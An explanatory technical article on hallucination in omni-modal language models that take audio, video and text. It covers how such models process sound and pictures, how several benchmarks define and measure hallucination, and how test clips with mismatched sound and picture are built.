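# Hallucination in omni-modal language models: defining it, measuring it and testing corrections

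## How an omni-modal model turns sound, pictures and text into an answer

An omni-modal language model takes text, images, video and audio as input and answers in text, and sometimes also in speech. Each kind of input is called a modality. Other names for these models in papers include omni LLM, OLLM and audio-visual LLM, where LLM stands for large language model. A user can give the model a video with its soundtrack and ask what happens in it, who is speaking, or whether an alarm is going off.

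Some answers describe things that are not in the input, which researchers call hallucination. They first studied it in models that take only images and text, where a typical hallucination is an object named in the answer but missing from the picture. Sound adds new kinds of error, because content in one modality can lead the model to make a false claim about another. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a street scene with a blue car and a woman walking a dog. The car and the dog are silent, and the only audible sound is the siren of an ambulance outside the frame. When asked to describe what can be seen and heard, the model reports a car engine and a barking dog and leaves out the siren.

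To see where that bark could come from, suppose the street clip lasts ten seconds and someone asks Qwen3-Omni, "Is the dog barking?" Alibaba's Qwen Team released this model in September 2025 with weights that anyone can download, which makes it convenient for research. Its successor, Qwen3.5-Omni, dates from April 2026 and works in much the same way, with a few differences in how it handles time.

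### From sound and pictures to tokens

A language model's tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words and parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. In Qwen3-Omni, this vocabulary has 151,643 regular entries. An embedding layer then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length *d*. All later computation uses these vectors, so sound and pictures must also be converted to vectors of length *d*.

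The figures for sound come from the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025). The system first resamples the soundtrack to 16,000 measurements a second, or 160,000 for the ten-second clip. From these it computes a mel-spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound has in each of 128 frequency bands. Each column covers 25 milliseconds and a new one starts every 10, so the clip produces about 1,000 columns. An audio encoder, a neural network of roughly 0.6 billion parameters, shortens this sequence eightfold to 125 audio tokens, each standing for about 80 milliseconds. A bark lasting a third of a second would occupy about four tokens.

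The Qwen Team trained this encoder on 20 million hours of audio. Nine tenths of the data was for speech recognition, mostly in Chinese and English, and the rest was for what the team calls audio understanding. The encoder was therefore trained on far more speech than other sounds, such as barks and sirens, which may affect its results on tests that consist mainly of those sounds.

Pictures go through a separate vision encoder of about 540 million parameters. Encoders of this type divide an image into small patches and turn each into a vector. Qwen3-Omni samples video frames at a variable rate, so video, unlike sound, does not produce a fixed number of tokens per second.

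The language model cannot use the encoders' vectors directly, so an adapter, a small trained network, maps them into the space that the text embeddings occupy. The adapter can be simple. *Audio-Visual Flamingo* (2026), the paper on another open model, describes one two-layer network for audio and another for vision. If *h*ₐ is the audio encoder's output and 𝒜 the audio adapter, the language model receives *a* = 𝒜(*h*ₐ). *OmniDrop* (2026), a paper on making omni-modal models faster, writes the result for a whole clip as a matrix with one row per token and *d* columns. For the street clip, the audio matrix would have 125 rows, and the language model handles each row much as it handles a word. An audio token need not correspond to any word, though, and later layers cannot recover sounds that the encoder discarded, such as a faint siren.

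### Putting the tokens in order of time

The model now has one stream of tokens from the frames and another from the soundtrack, and has to match them up in time. A common solution is to cut both streams into short chunks, typically two seconds long, and interleave them, so the model gets the visual tokens of the first chunk, then its audio tokens, then the visual tokens of the second, and so on. The older Qwen2.5-Omni worked like this, and would have split the street clip into five chunks.

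Qwen3-Omni dropped the fixed chunks. It gives every audio token a time number that goes up by one for each 80 milliseconds, and gives each video frame the number that matches its timestamp. Sound and video frames from 3.2 seconds into the clip therefore both have the number 40. Visual tokens also carry a row and a column number for their place in the image. The model applies these numbers through rotary position embedding, which rotates parts of each token's vectors by angles that depend on the token's position. When the model compares two tokens, the result then depends partly on how far apart they are. Of the 64 angles, Qwen3-Omni uses 24 for time, 20 for row and 20 for column. If a question follows the clip, its words get the next unused numbers.

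Qwen3.5-Omni, the successor, keeps the time numbers but relies on them less. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), the numbers assigned to visual tokens become too sparse in long videos, and training a model to use them takes a lot of data spread evenly over different frame rates. Qwen3.5-Omni therefore also puts a written timestamp, in seconds, before each segment of video, and inserts more at random intervals in audio. Its audio tokens are coarser, at 160 milliseconds each, so the street clip would yield only 62 or 63. A 100-millisecond click is longer than one audio token in Qwen3-Omni but shorter than one in Qwen3.5-Omni, so the two models may perform differently on test items that depend on very brief sounds.

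Time numbers can place a voice and a moving mouth at the same moment, but they don't indicate whether the voice came from that mouth. If two people are in view, the later layers have to determine which of them spoke, and the model can attribute a real remark to the wrong person.

### Attention and the choice of the next token

The combined sequence passes through a stack of layers, and in each of them a mechanism called attention moves information between tokens. Every token's vector produces three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the query of one token with the keys of the others, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to average the values. In the notation of Selvakumar and colleagues, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices *Q*, *K* and *V*, the operation is

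$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V$$

Here *d*ₖ is the length of a key, and softmax turns scores into positive weights that sum to one. The mask *M* is zero for a token's own position and all earlier ones, and minus infinity for later ones, so no token can draw on anything after it. When the question follows the clip, the word "barking" can draw on every frame and every moment of sound. The clip's tokens cannot draw on the question, so the model processes the soundtrack the same way whether the user asks about a dog or a siren.

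The layer adds the output of attention to the token's existing vector, then adds the output of a second small network, and passes the sum to the next layer. After a few layers, an audio token can contain a good deal of information from the frames before it. The model generates its answer from the vector at the end of the question, which combines information from the frames, the soundtrack and the wording. A model can learn to keep what was audible separate from what was visible, but the architecture does not force it to.

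At the last layer the model multiplies the final token's vector by a large matrix and obtains one raw score, or logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. For a yes/no question the important quantity is the gap between two of them. Counting only those two answers,

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_{\text{yes}}-z_{\text{no}})}}$$

where *z* stands for a logit. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of two in favor of "yes" gives 88%. There is always some gap, so the model gives some answer even when the clip hardly bears on the question, unless training has made a reply such as "I can't tell" more probable than both.

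To write a longer answer, the model repeats this step, each time picking a token, adding it to the sequence and computing the logits again. Later tokens depend on the answer so far as well as on the clip, so if the model writes "a dog barks" when no dog barked, it can go on to describe the bark in more detail. In the Qwen models, a component called the Thinker writes the text and another, the Talker, turns it into speech.

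### Guessing without looking or listening

A language model can answer "Is the dog barking?" without a clip because the network at its core learned from text which words tend to follow which, and text often describes dogs barking. The language prior is the answer the model would give from the wording of the question alone.

Such priors can be strong, partly because people tend to ask about things that are there. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal and colleagues (2017) reported that in VQA, a widely used collection of questions about images, answering "yes" to every question that began with "Do you see a" was right 87% of the time, without looking at the picture. A model trained on data like this scores well on such questions for a habit of answering "yes" that doesn't depend on the picture.

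The shift is the change in the gap between the "yes" and "no" logits when the clip is added to the question. If the question alone gives a gap of +2 and the silent dog shifts it by −1.5, the remaining gap is +0.5. The model still answers "yes", with a probability of 62%, even though the soundtrack moved it a long way in the right direction. The model does not compute the original gap and the shift separately, but anyone can measure them by asking the question with and without the clip. A wrong answer of this sort needs a different remedy from one where the sound had no influence.

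A model can infer even more about the sound from the picture than from the wording. People usually point the camera at whatever is making the noise, and the movement that makes it is often visible too, such as a hammer falling. Selvakumar and colleagues note that sound and picture are highly correlated in natural video, and that clips in which every sound comes from outside the frame are rare. If 80 out of 100 clips showing a dog contain barking, a model that ignores the soundtrack and reports barking whenever it detects a dog will be right 80 times. A model can also make the reverse inference, from a bark to a dog that may not be in the picture.

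Replacing a video's soundtrack can show how much a model infers sound from the picture. Selvakumar and colleagues took clips from AudioCaps, a set of YouTube videos with human-written descriptions of their sound, and replaced the soundtrack in half of their 500 test items. They asked Qwen2.5-Omni to describe what it saw and heard, and had another language model grade how faithful each description was to the audio. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 60% on the ordinary clips and 23% on the altered ones. The grades agreed fairly well with human judgments (rank correlation 0.82). The strangeness of the altered clips may explain some of the drop, but a drop this large is hard to explain unless the model was inferring much of the sound in ordinary clips from the picture.

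This kind of inference is often useful. A muffled thud is easier to identify if a door is closing on screen, and a person would use the same clue. But the inference does harm when the user wants to know what is actually on the soundtrack.

### Object hallucination and the existence question

Image-and-text models had the same problem earlier, within a single picture. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach et al., 2018) showed that captioning systems mention objects that are not in the image, and linked part of the problem to language priors. The error is more likely with things that usually appear together. For example, a caption for a picture of a laid table may mention a fork even if there isn't one.

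*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li et al., 2023) introduced POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which set the pattern for later work. POPE asks the model questions such as "Is there a fork in the image?" instead of having it describe the image freely. The standard version uses 500 photographs from COCO, a large collection with labeled objects. It asks six questions about each photograph, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 50%.

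The test's difficulty depends on which absent objects it asks about. Li and colleagues chose them at random, from the most common objects in the whole collection, or, in what they called the adversarial setting, from the objects that most often appear alongside those in the photograph. InstructBLIP, one of the better models of the time, had an accuracy of about 89% on random objects, 83% on common ones and 72% in the adversarial setting. In all three settings it recognized about 95% of the objects that were present, so the decline came entirely from questions whose correct answer was "no". Calculated from these figures, the share of absent objects it wrongly accepted was about 18% in the random setting and about half in the adversarial one. Several weaker models answered "yes" to nearly everything.

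The models in that study are long out of date, and their scores are a poor guide to current ones, but the test design is still in use. Yes/no answers can be scored without a judge to interpret a paragraph of prose, and the adversarial setting showed that a test with implausible wrong answers can make a model look much better than it is. In video with sound, the equivalent of asking about a plausible but absent fork is asking whether a silent dog on screen is barking. Selvakumar and colleagues used free descriptions instead of yes/no questions because a model can often get a yes/no question right by superficial pattern matching.

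### Yes-or-no answers as a product

Companies now sell "decision models", which only answer questions of this restricted kind. The first was Jev, from the startup TypeSafe AI, in September 2026, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Google enters decision model market with Gemini Decisions API*. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare extended the idea to sound and video on October 9 with Clef-omni, which it announced in *Introducing Clef-omni with full multimodality* (2026). Clef-omni writes no text but scores every allowed answer in one pass, and for a yes/no question it returns the probability of "yes". The sample request in Cloudflare's *Clef-omni adds audio and video input* asks whether a machine sounds free of rattling and whether its fan is running in the video. Cloudflare built Clef-omni on Qwen3-Omni, as 杨 (2026) reported in *Cloudflare推出开放权重决策AI模型Clef-omni*, so most of the path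 described above applies to it directly. The company lists trust and safety among the uses of its Clef models, meaning that a customer scores what users upload against a written policy and acts on the probability. Google followed on November 11 with the Gemini Decisions API, which accepts text, audio, images and video and attaches a confidence score to each answer. Google also recommends its Gemini models in general for moderating all four kinds of content, in Google Cloud's *Gemini for safety filtering and content moderation*. The five benchmarks in Cloudflare's release notes don't show whether such a model uses the audio, because the notes also give scores on all five for the original Clef, which accepts no audio. Accurate confidence scores don't show it either. Choi and Yu (2026), in *Gemini Decisions API*, describe Google's decisions as "calibrated", which normally means that answers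 given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. If four out of five dogs visible in a set of videos are barking, a model can meet that standard without using the audio by answering "yes" with 80% confidence whenever it is asked whether a visible dog is barking.

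## Deciding what counts as a hallucination

Researchers don't all use the same rule for deciding which answers count as hallucinations. Almost any rule counts a report of barking when no dog barked. The rules differ on whether to count a model's failure to mention a siren, its attribution of a real siren to the wrong vehicle, or a correct answer it gave without using the soundtrack. Two teams can therefore publish different hallucination rates for the same model even if neither made a mistake.

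### Answers that don't match the input

The simplest rule is to compare the model's answer with its input. *The Curse of Multi-Modalities* (Leng, Xing and colleagues, 2024) defines hallucination as a discrepancy between "the factual multimodal input and the generated textual output". Its benchmark, CMM, pairs each of 1,200 clips with two yes/no questions, one about an object or event in the clip and one about an object or event that is absent.

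Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OmniHallu*, use a broader rule, which also covers claims that the input merely fails to support. If 𝒢 is the set of facts that follow from the input, and φ(*ŷ*) is any claim in the answer *ŷ*, the answer is hallucinated when

$$\exists\ \phi(\hat{y}) \notin \mathcal{G}$$

The difference matters for claims that the input neither confirms nor rules out. Suppose a model says that the woman in the street clip is on her way home, and nothing in the clip supports or contradicts this. Under a rule based on contradiction, this claim would not be a hallucination, but Yang and colleagues would count it as one. In research on text summaries, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one goes beyond it and may even be true.

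Yang and colleagues sort false claims into four types: objects, attributes, relations and events. Their benchmark, OmniHallu-Bench, tests images, video and audio separately, so it can't show whether a picture misled the model about a sound. (Two other benchmarks from 2026, OmniHalluBench and OmniHalluc-L, have confusingly similar names. Both come up below.)

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, argue that every definition of hallucination depends on three choices, which researchers often leave unstated. The first is the reference world, which determines what is true. The second is how much of that world the model can observe. The third is a conflict policy, which determines what takes priority when sources disagree. Once these are fixed, each claim in an answer is true, false or unknown, and only a false claim makes the answer a hallucination.

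The rule for resolving conflicts between general knowledge and the input affects which answers count as hallucinations. Some CMM videos contradict common sense, for example by showing a black banana. For a question about a yellow banana, general knowledge suggests "yes", but the correct answer in CMM is "no" because the benchmark gives priority to the video.

### One clip, two lists of facts

In a test of object hallucination such as POPE, one list of objects settles every question, because a fork is either in the photograph or not. A video with sound needs two lists. Let *V* be the set of things visible in the clip and *A* the set of things audible in it. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *AVHBench*, divide the contents of their clips along these lines:

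- things both visible and audible, *V* ∩ *A*
- things visible but silent, *V* \ *A*
- things audible but out of view, *A* \ *V*

In the street scene, *V* contains a car, a woman and a dog, and *A* contains only an ambulance. "Dog" is therefore correct in an answer about what is visible but wrong in one about what is audible. A checker with a single list of everything in the clip would wrongly accept both "I can hear the dog" and "I can see the ambulance".

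Sounds, unlike objects, are also events. The dog may be in view for all ten seconds while its bark lasts only a fraction of a second, so CMM's questions about sounds refer only to events. The correct answer also depends on which event the question names. If the dog only whimpers, the answer is "yes" to AVHBench's question, "Is the dog making sound in the audio?", but "no" to CMM's question, "Did you hear dog barking in the audio?"

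A microphone also picks up things that the camera misses. POPE can treat anything outside the picture as absent. But a description of the street scene should mention the siren and could reasonably mention an ambulance, even though no frame shows one. A checker built for pictures would mark the ambulance as a hallucination.

Finally, an answer can be false even though everything it mentions is in the input. A model describing a photograph, for example, may put the fork on the wrong side of the plate. When a clip has sound, the model can also get relations between audio and video wrong, such as which person spoke, which object made a noise, or whether a noise came before or after something on screen.

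### Errors that another modality causes

Kim and colleagues study a narrower class of error, in which the content of one modality causes a false claim about another, and they test for it in both directions. A video-driven audio hallucination is a report of an absent sound, prompted by the sight of its usual source, such as barking when the video shows a silent dog. An audio-driven video hallucination is a report of something visible that isn't there, prompted by its sound, such as an ambulance that can be heard but not seen. Each question names the modality it is about, as in "Is the dog making sound in the audio?" and "Is the ambulance visible in the video?"

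Under this definition, a hallucination is a false claim caused by the other modality. A wrong answer to one of these questions shows only that the claim is false. The model may have misheard a faint noise, or it may say "yes" to everything. Selvakumar and colleagues found that models answered 75.6% of AVHBench's video-driven audio questions correctly with both audio and video, and 73.0% without the video. If the video had caused most of the errors, removing it should have raised accuracy. It may have misled the models on some clips and helped them on others, which an average would hide. Even so, the error rate on these questions does not, by itself, measure how often video causes hallucinations.

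CMM's six categories are also named after causes. Three are forms of "dominance", in which the model relies too heavily on one modality or on its knowledge of language. The other three are "spurious correlations", in which the model has learned from its training data that two things go together and reports one because the other is present.

| CMM category | What the clip contains | False answer |
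|---|---|---|
| Visual dominance | A hammer in view, with only speech and birdsong on the soundtrack | Hammering is audible |
| Audio dominance | Thunder and dark clouds, but no lightning | Lightning is visible |
| Language dominance | Fingers on a tiny skateboard, wearing shoes | The shoes are on feet |
| Visual-language correlation | A person without a phone | A phone is visible |
| Audio-language correlation | A dog whimpering | Barking is audible |
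| Visual-audio-language correlation | Birdsong, with no trees in view | Trees are visible |

CMM's clips for language dominance and visual-language correlation have no sound, and its clips for audio-language correlation have no picture. In these three categories, which are half of CMM's total, video cannot mislead the model about audio, or audio about video. An overall CMM score therefore does not measure cross-modal hallucination as Kim and colleagues define it.

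The categories also overlap. The silent hammer could equally be an example of a learned correlation between hammers and hammering, and the missing trees could be an example of audio dominance. The categories differ mainly in how Leng and colleagues chose the questions. For visual and audio dominance, they looked for clips in which a visible object was silent or a sound had no visible source. For the correlations, they counted which objects and events appear most often, or most often together, in the captions of large training datasets.

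They did test whether the supposed causes were real. When they blurred the hammer video, the model VideoLLaMA2-7B became less likely to report hammering, and when they added noise to the thunder, it became less likely to report lightning. Blurring the skateboard video instead made the model more likely to say the shoes were on feet, as one would expect if it was relying on what it knew about shoes. Each of these tests used a single example and the same model. The evidence on correlations is broader, with 200 samples for each type and three models. Wrong answers were more common for pairs that often occur together in the captions. This makes it plausible that such causes operate in general, but it doesn't identify the cause of any particular wrong answer, especially one from a different model.

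### Real evidence wrongly joined

Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *OmniHalluc-L* that the typical error in long videos is misbinding, their term for when a model correctly identifies a remark and an event but attaches the remark to the wrong speaker, moment or scene. Their benchmark draws on 638 videos averaging 24 minutes, long enough for the same people, places and sounds to recur.

The test pairs each true claim about a video with a false one that uses the same evidence and changes only how it fits together. For the street scene, the true claim might be "The siren comes from outside the frame" and the false one "The siren comes from the blue car". A model gets credit only if it accepts the true claim and rejects the false one. A model that only recognizes a siren and a blue car has no basis for telling the two claims apart.

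Dong and colleagues group these errors into three families. In cross-stream temporal errors, the model puts sounds and visible events in the wrong order or gets the start or end of one wrong. In spurious co-occurrence, it joins real sounds, scenes and actions that don't belong together, sometimes from different parts of the video. In long-horizon attribution errors, it loses track of who spoke, who a person is, or where a sound came from across distant moments.

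Speech produces many errors of this kind because words can describe things that are not happening. A bark is good evidence that a dog is barking now, but the words "roll out that dough" are evidence only that someone said them. The cook may have rolled the dough earlier, or may do it later or not at all. Kim and colleagues acknowledged that AVHBench focuses on environmental sounds and may miss the effects of speech.

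Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SVHalluc*, took up these effects with 2,405 questions about cooking videos. Half of their six tasks concern meaning:

- whether the speech as a whole describes what is on screen, when the researchers have sometimes substituted speech from another video
- whether an object is visible, when the speaker may only have mentioned it
- whether an event is visible, when the false version joins an action from the speech to an object from the picture, or the reverse

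The other tasks concern time. The model must determine whether the event the speaker describes is happening at that moment, whether it comes before, during or after the speech, and what is visibly happening while the speaker talks about something else.

When Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3-Omni, the open model introduced earlier, whether the described event was happening at that moment, it said "yes" every time the event was happening and nearly every time it wasn't. Its accuracy was 51%, where guessing would give 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, reached 85%. Qwen3-Omni's transcripts had a word error rate of only about 9%, so a model can transcribe most of a soundtrack correctly and still make false claims about the picture because of the audio.

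Zhang and colleagues also have evidence that the speech caused errors in some tasks. When they removed the audio, Qwen3-Omni's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% on objects and from 74% to 87% on events that mix speech and picture. The figures for mixed events need some caution because the model also scored 80% on them with the audio and no picture, so many of the false events must have been recognizable without the video.

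### Relying on the wrong evidence

In *OmniConfess*, Rong, Luo and colleagues (2026) say a model hallucinates when it relies on irrelevant evidence or makes too little use of relevant evidence. For each type of question, a rule marks every input as relevant or irrelevant. If the question is whether barking is audible, the soundtrack is relevant and the picture is not. They then remove one input at a time, measure how much each part of the answer depended on it, and label the dependence as aligned, under-reliant, over-reliant or dominant.

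Rong and colleagues' definition differs in kind from the others because, taken literally, it can count a correct answer as a hallucination. Suppose a clip shows a dog and the dog is barking. Two models say that they can hear it, one based on the soundtrack and the other based on seeing the dog. Both answers match the clip and neither combines evidence wrongly, but the second would still be a hallucination under this definition.

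Someone needs only the clip and the answer to apply a definition based on contradiction or misbinding. Rong and colleagues' account also requires access to the model, because identical answers can rest on different evidence. The causal part of Kim and colleagues' definition also requires access to the model, but it applies only to claims that are already false.

Relying on the right input doesn't guarantee a correct answer either, as Rong and colleagues acknowledge. In one of their examples, the question was whether a cat looked happy, and the reference answer was "yes". The model correctly described the cat as sitting on a suitcase with open eyes and upright ears, but said that it did not look happy. The model used the right evidence but interpreted it differently from the reference answer, and people might also disagree about whether the cat looked happy.

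Rong and colleagues' main scores also measure something narrower than hallucination as they describe it. Their benchmark, OmniHalluBench, contains 3,540 examples from six existing datasets, and the main scores compare answers with reference answers. A correct answer gets full credit whichever input produced it. The reduction in hallucination they report on this benchmark therefore mainly shows that their method makes more answers correct.

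### The siren scene under each definition

The street scene shows how much the definitions differ. The invented bark and the missing siren come from Selvakumar and colleagues' example, and the other answers in the table are hypothetical.

| Answer | Leng and colleagues: doesn't match the input | Kim and colleagues: false because of another modality | Dong and colleagues: real evidence wrongly joined | Rong and colleagues: wrong use of evidence |
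|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A dog is barking." | Yes | Yes, if the sight of the dog prompted it | No, there is no bark to attribute | Yes, if it rests on the picture |
| "An ambulance is visible." | Yes | Yes, if the siren prompted it | No, there is no visible ambulance | Yes, if it rests on the siren |
| "The siren comes from the blue car." | Yes | Yes, if the sight of the car prompted it | Yes | Unclear, since both inputs are relevant |
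| "An alarm bell is ringing." (the model misheard the siren) | Yes | No | No | No |
| A description that leaves out the siren | No, if everything in it is true | No | No | Yes, if the model neglected the soundtrack |
| "No, the dog isn't barking." (the model judged only from its closed mouth) | No | No | No | Yes |

No answer counts as a hallucination under all four definitions without some further condition. Attributing the siren to the car comes closest. AVHBench could catch that error with the question "Is the car making sound in the audio?", but would put it in the same category as the invented bark, even though the model detected a real siren and only got its source wrong.

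### Ruling on the hard cases

The most practical rule for measurement is to count an answer as a hallucination if it affirms something false about the modality it describes. A hallucination should be called "cross-modal" only if there is also evidence that the other modality changed the answer. This rule covers binding errors, in which the parts are real but the relation between them is false. Omissions and reliance on the wrong input are counted separately.

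Under this rule, a reasonable inference from a sound to an unseen object is not a hallucination as long as the model presents it as an inference. "There is probably an ambulance nearby" is a sensible response to a siren, while "I can see an ambulance" is false. Liu and colleagues make the related point that evaluators shouldn't treat "X is likely true" as "X is true". The sound must also support everything in the inference. A siren suggests an emergency vehicle, but a model that describes the vehicle as white with a blue stripe has made up those details.

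Test clips that use a soundtrack from another video complicate this. If the siren came from a different recording, there may have been no ambulance near the street. The inference would then be false of the real street but still reasonable given the clip. Answers should be judged against the clip, since otherwise the test penalizes a model for drawing the conclusion a careful person would draw.

Omissions are harder to classify, because people who rely on the answer may care more about a missed siren than an invented bark. Rong and colleagues count an omission as a hallucination when the model neglected relevant evidence. A broad reading of "discrepancy" might include omissions too, but Leng and colleagues score the two separately. In CMM, a wrong "no" about a sound that is present lowers perception accuracy, while a wrong "yes" about an absent sound lowers hallucination resistance. It makes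 sense to keep this separation in free descriptions and report omissions as misses. But a description that says "the street is silent" when a siren is audible makes a false claim about the soundtrack, so it counts as a hallucination.

Some published scores combine missed sounds with invented ones. Selvakumar and colleagues told the language model that graded the descriptions to penalize invented sounds, but in their sample grades they also took off marks for missing ones. One sample description gets 0.5 out of 1 because it mentions a baby crying but leaves out a man's laugh. Another gets 0.8 because it identifies a running engine but adds wind that isn't there. Qwen2.5-Omni's score of 23% on their altered clips therefore reflects both sounds it missed and sounds it invented.

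Plain misperception, such as hearing the siren as a bell, should count as a hallucination but not as a cross-modal one. The user receives a false statement about the soundtrack, even if some researchers might prefer to call it a recognition error and the remedy may well be a better audio encoder. Mishearing is also difficult to separate from guessing in practice. In CMM's example of a whimpering dog, a model that reports barking may have confused two similar sounds, or it may have recognized a dog and guessed the most common sound that dogs make. Leng and colleagues attribute the error to a learned correlation, but a single "yes" is compatible with both explanations.

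A correct answer that rests on the wrong modality should not count toward the hallucination rate, because the user still gets a true answer. It is worth measuring separately, though, because a model that infers barking from the sight of a dog will fail when the dog is silent. People can also disagree about which inputs are relevant. People watch a speaker's lips in a noisy room, and a model that does the same isn't necessarily making a mistake, even if the question is about what the speaker said. Some questions, such as "Which of the two dogs is barking?", require both the picture and the sound.

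The last difficulty is that some questions don't say which modality they are about. "Is there an ambulance in the video?" could refer to the picture alone or to the whole recording, and for the street scene the answers differ. "Is the dog barking?" has a clear answer when the soundtrack contains only a siren, but if an unseen dog were barking, the answer would depend on whether "the dog" meant the one on screen. AVHBench also asks whether the video and audio match in "context". For the street scene, one person might say "yes" because sirens are common on streets, and another "no" because nothing in view is making the sound. Kim and colleagues treat original soundtracks as matching and swapped ones as not matching.

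An evaluator should not count an answer as a hallucination if it is true under an ordinary reading of the question. Evaluators usually avoid ambiguity by naming the modality in the question, as CMM and AVHBench do when asking about particular objects and sounds, and by dropping items that remain unclear, as Kim and colleagues' annotators did. Users of a finished product write their own questions, so the model has to resolve any ambiguity in its answer, for example by saying, "I can hear an ambulance, but I can't see one."

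## Building test items in which sound and picture disagree

An ordinary clip usually can't show whether a model used the soundtrack, because the picture leads to the same answer. In the earlier example, a model that reported barking whenever it saw a dog was correct on 80 of 100 clips. If a tester adds 100 clips that show no dog, five of them with barking from off screen, the model will be correct on 175 of the 200, or 87.5%. Only the other 25, where the picture and soundtrack suggest different answers, can distinguish it from a model that uses the soundtrack.

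A useful test needs far more clips with mismatched sound and picture than a random sample provides. The tester can search for natural mismatches, replace the soundtrack of an existing clip, or keep the clip unchanged and write a false claim about how its sounds and images fit together.

The more completely sound and picture must disagree, the harder it is to find suitable clips. Clips in which every sound comes from outside the frame are rare, so Selvakumar and colleagues swapped soundtracks instead. A clip with one silent object in view is much easier to find, since almost any street has a parked car. For the visual and audio dominance categories of CMM, Leng and colleagues needed only one silent object or one unseen source per clip, and they found 400 suitable clips in AudioCaps without altering any.

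### Sorting what is seen from what is heard

For AVHBench, Kim and colleagues started with test clips from AudioCaps and from VALOR, a collection of videos whose captions cover both sound and picture. The captions describe the main sounds but omit much of what is visible, so the researchers used an image-tagging model, RAM++, to list the visible objects. They then gave GPT-4 the caption, the tags and three human-prepared examples, and had it sort the contents into visible sources and their sounds, visible but silent objects, and off-screen sources and their sounds. In one clip, a woman laughs and talks while a horse clip-clops. The sorted version lists the horse as a visible source; a dog, a tree and grass as silent objects; and the woman as an off-screen source.

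A fixed rule turns these lists into questions:

| Question | Used when the answer is "yes" | Used when the answer is "no" | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it making sound in the audio? | Visible source (the horse) | Visible but silent object (the dog) | 2,290 |
| Is it visible in the video? | Visible source (the horse) | Off-screen source (the woman) | 1,136 |
| Do video and audio match in context? | Clip with its original soundtrack | Clip with a swapped soundtrack | 1,876 |

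Half the answers in each row are "yes". The questions total 5,302, although an early preprint by Kim and colleagues gives 5,816 in its introduction and 5,302 in its table.

The rule penalizes models that answer from the wrong modality. Everything named in the audio questions is visible, so a model that answers "yes" whenever something is visible gets only half of them right. Likewise, everything named in the video questions is audible, so a model that answers "yes" whenever something is audible gets only half of those right.

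However, many of the silent objects are things that rarely make noise. Some of the published questions are about whether a bed, a bush or snow is making sound, and trees appear in the benchmark more often than dogs (113 times against 94). A model can answer "no" about a bush from its language prior alone. A silent dog makes a much better item because dogs often bark, so the prior can lead the model to answer "yes".

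### Where wrong labels come from

GPT-4 sorted the clips, with instructions to treat anything in the caption as in view if it also appeared among the visual tags, and as out of view otherwise. If RAM++ misses a woman who is plainly visible, she is labelled an off-screen source. The answer key then lists "no" for "Is the woman visible in the video?", and a model that correctly answers "yes" is marked wrong.

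A false tag does less damage. RAM++ tagged a plane in a clip that had none, and GPT-4 listed the plane as a silent object. "No" would still have been the right answer to a question about the plane's sound, but with no plane on screen, the item would not have tested whether the picture misleads the model. Captions also cause errors. The procedure treats an object as silent if the caption doesn't mention it making a sound, so if a caption omits an object's faint noise, the answer can be wrongly marked "no".

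Kim and colleagues had people check the sorted lists and then the questions. For the questions, one annotator reviewed the machine-made answers, a second reviewed them with errors planted in about 10%, and a third answered from scratch. A majority vote settled each answer. All three agreed on 94.4% of the questions, though starting two of them from machine-made answers may have raised the agreement.

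Human checkers corrected about 20% of the test's answers. If those errors had stayed in, a perfect model would have scored about 80%. Anyone who copies the procedure should therefore budget for the human check. Kim and colleagues skipped it for their 87,624 training questions, so the training set probably contains many more wrong labels than the test.

Changing the input can also make a label wrong. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026), a study of omni-modal models that judge sound from the picture, used a model that accepts only a single image, so it gave the model the middle frame of each AVHBench video along with the full soundtrack. If a horse leaves before the middle of the clip, it is visible in the video but not in that frame, and a model that answers "no" when asked whether the horse is visible is describing its input correctly. The same study found 2,092 distinct video identifiers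 behind the 5,302 questions, while Kim and colleagues report 2,136 videos. Videos used only for the captioning task might explain the difference.

### Replacing the soundtrack

Of AVHBench's 2,136 videos, 1,106 are original and 1,030 have a swapped soundtrack. Swapping soundtracks takes little work, produces as many mismatches as the tester wants, and breaks the usual link between sight and sound.

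Kim and colleagues chose the replacements at random, and a random replacement sometimes fits, since traffic noise from one street suits another street equally well. Selvakumar and colleagues chose theirs more carefully. For every clip they took five human captions of the sound, used a language model to turn each caption into a vector that represents its meaning, and averaged the five to get *a*ᵢ. They did the same with one description of the picture, written by GPT-4.1 from the video alone, to get *v*ᵢ. A standard procedure, the Hungarian algorithm, then found the one-to-one pairing π of soundtracks and videos with the lowest total similarity:

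$$\pi^{*}=\arg\min_{\pi}\sum_{i}\cos\left(a_{\pi(i)},\,v_i\right)$$

They kept the 250 least similar pairs. In one of these, a black bird sits on a wire while the soundtrack has a man talking, running water and tapping. Nobody could guess those sounds from the picture, which is what the test requires. But the sounds could still belong to the scene, because the man could be standing next to the camera. The clip therefore suits questions about what is audible better than questions about whether sound and picture match.

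Even with careful pairing, swapping combines a scene with sounds from somewhere else entirely, which few real recordings do. A model's error rate on swapped clips may therefore be a poor predictor of its error rate in use, so researchers should report results for original and swapped clips separately.

A swap can also make a label ambiguous. One swapped clip in AVHBench has the question "Is the man making sound in the audio?" If a video shows one man and the new soundtrack contains another man's voice, the word "man" appears in both the caption and the tags, so he would count as a visible source under GPT-4's instruction. But a viewer who notices that his lips don't match the words would say he isn't speaking.

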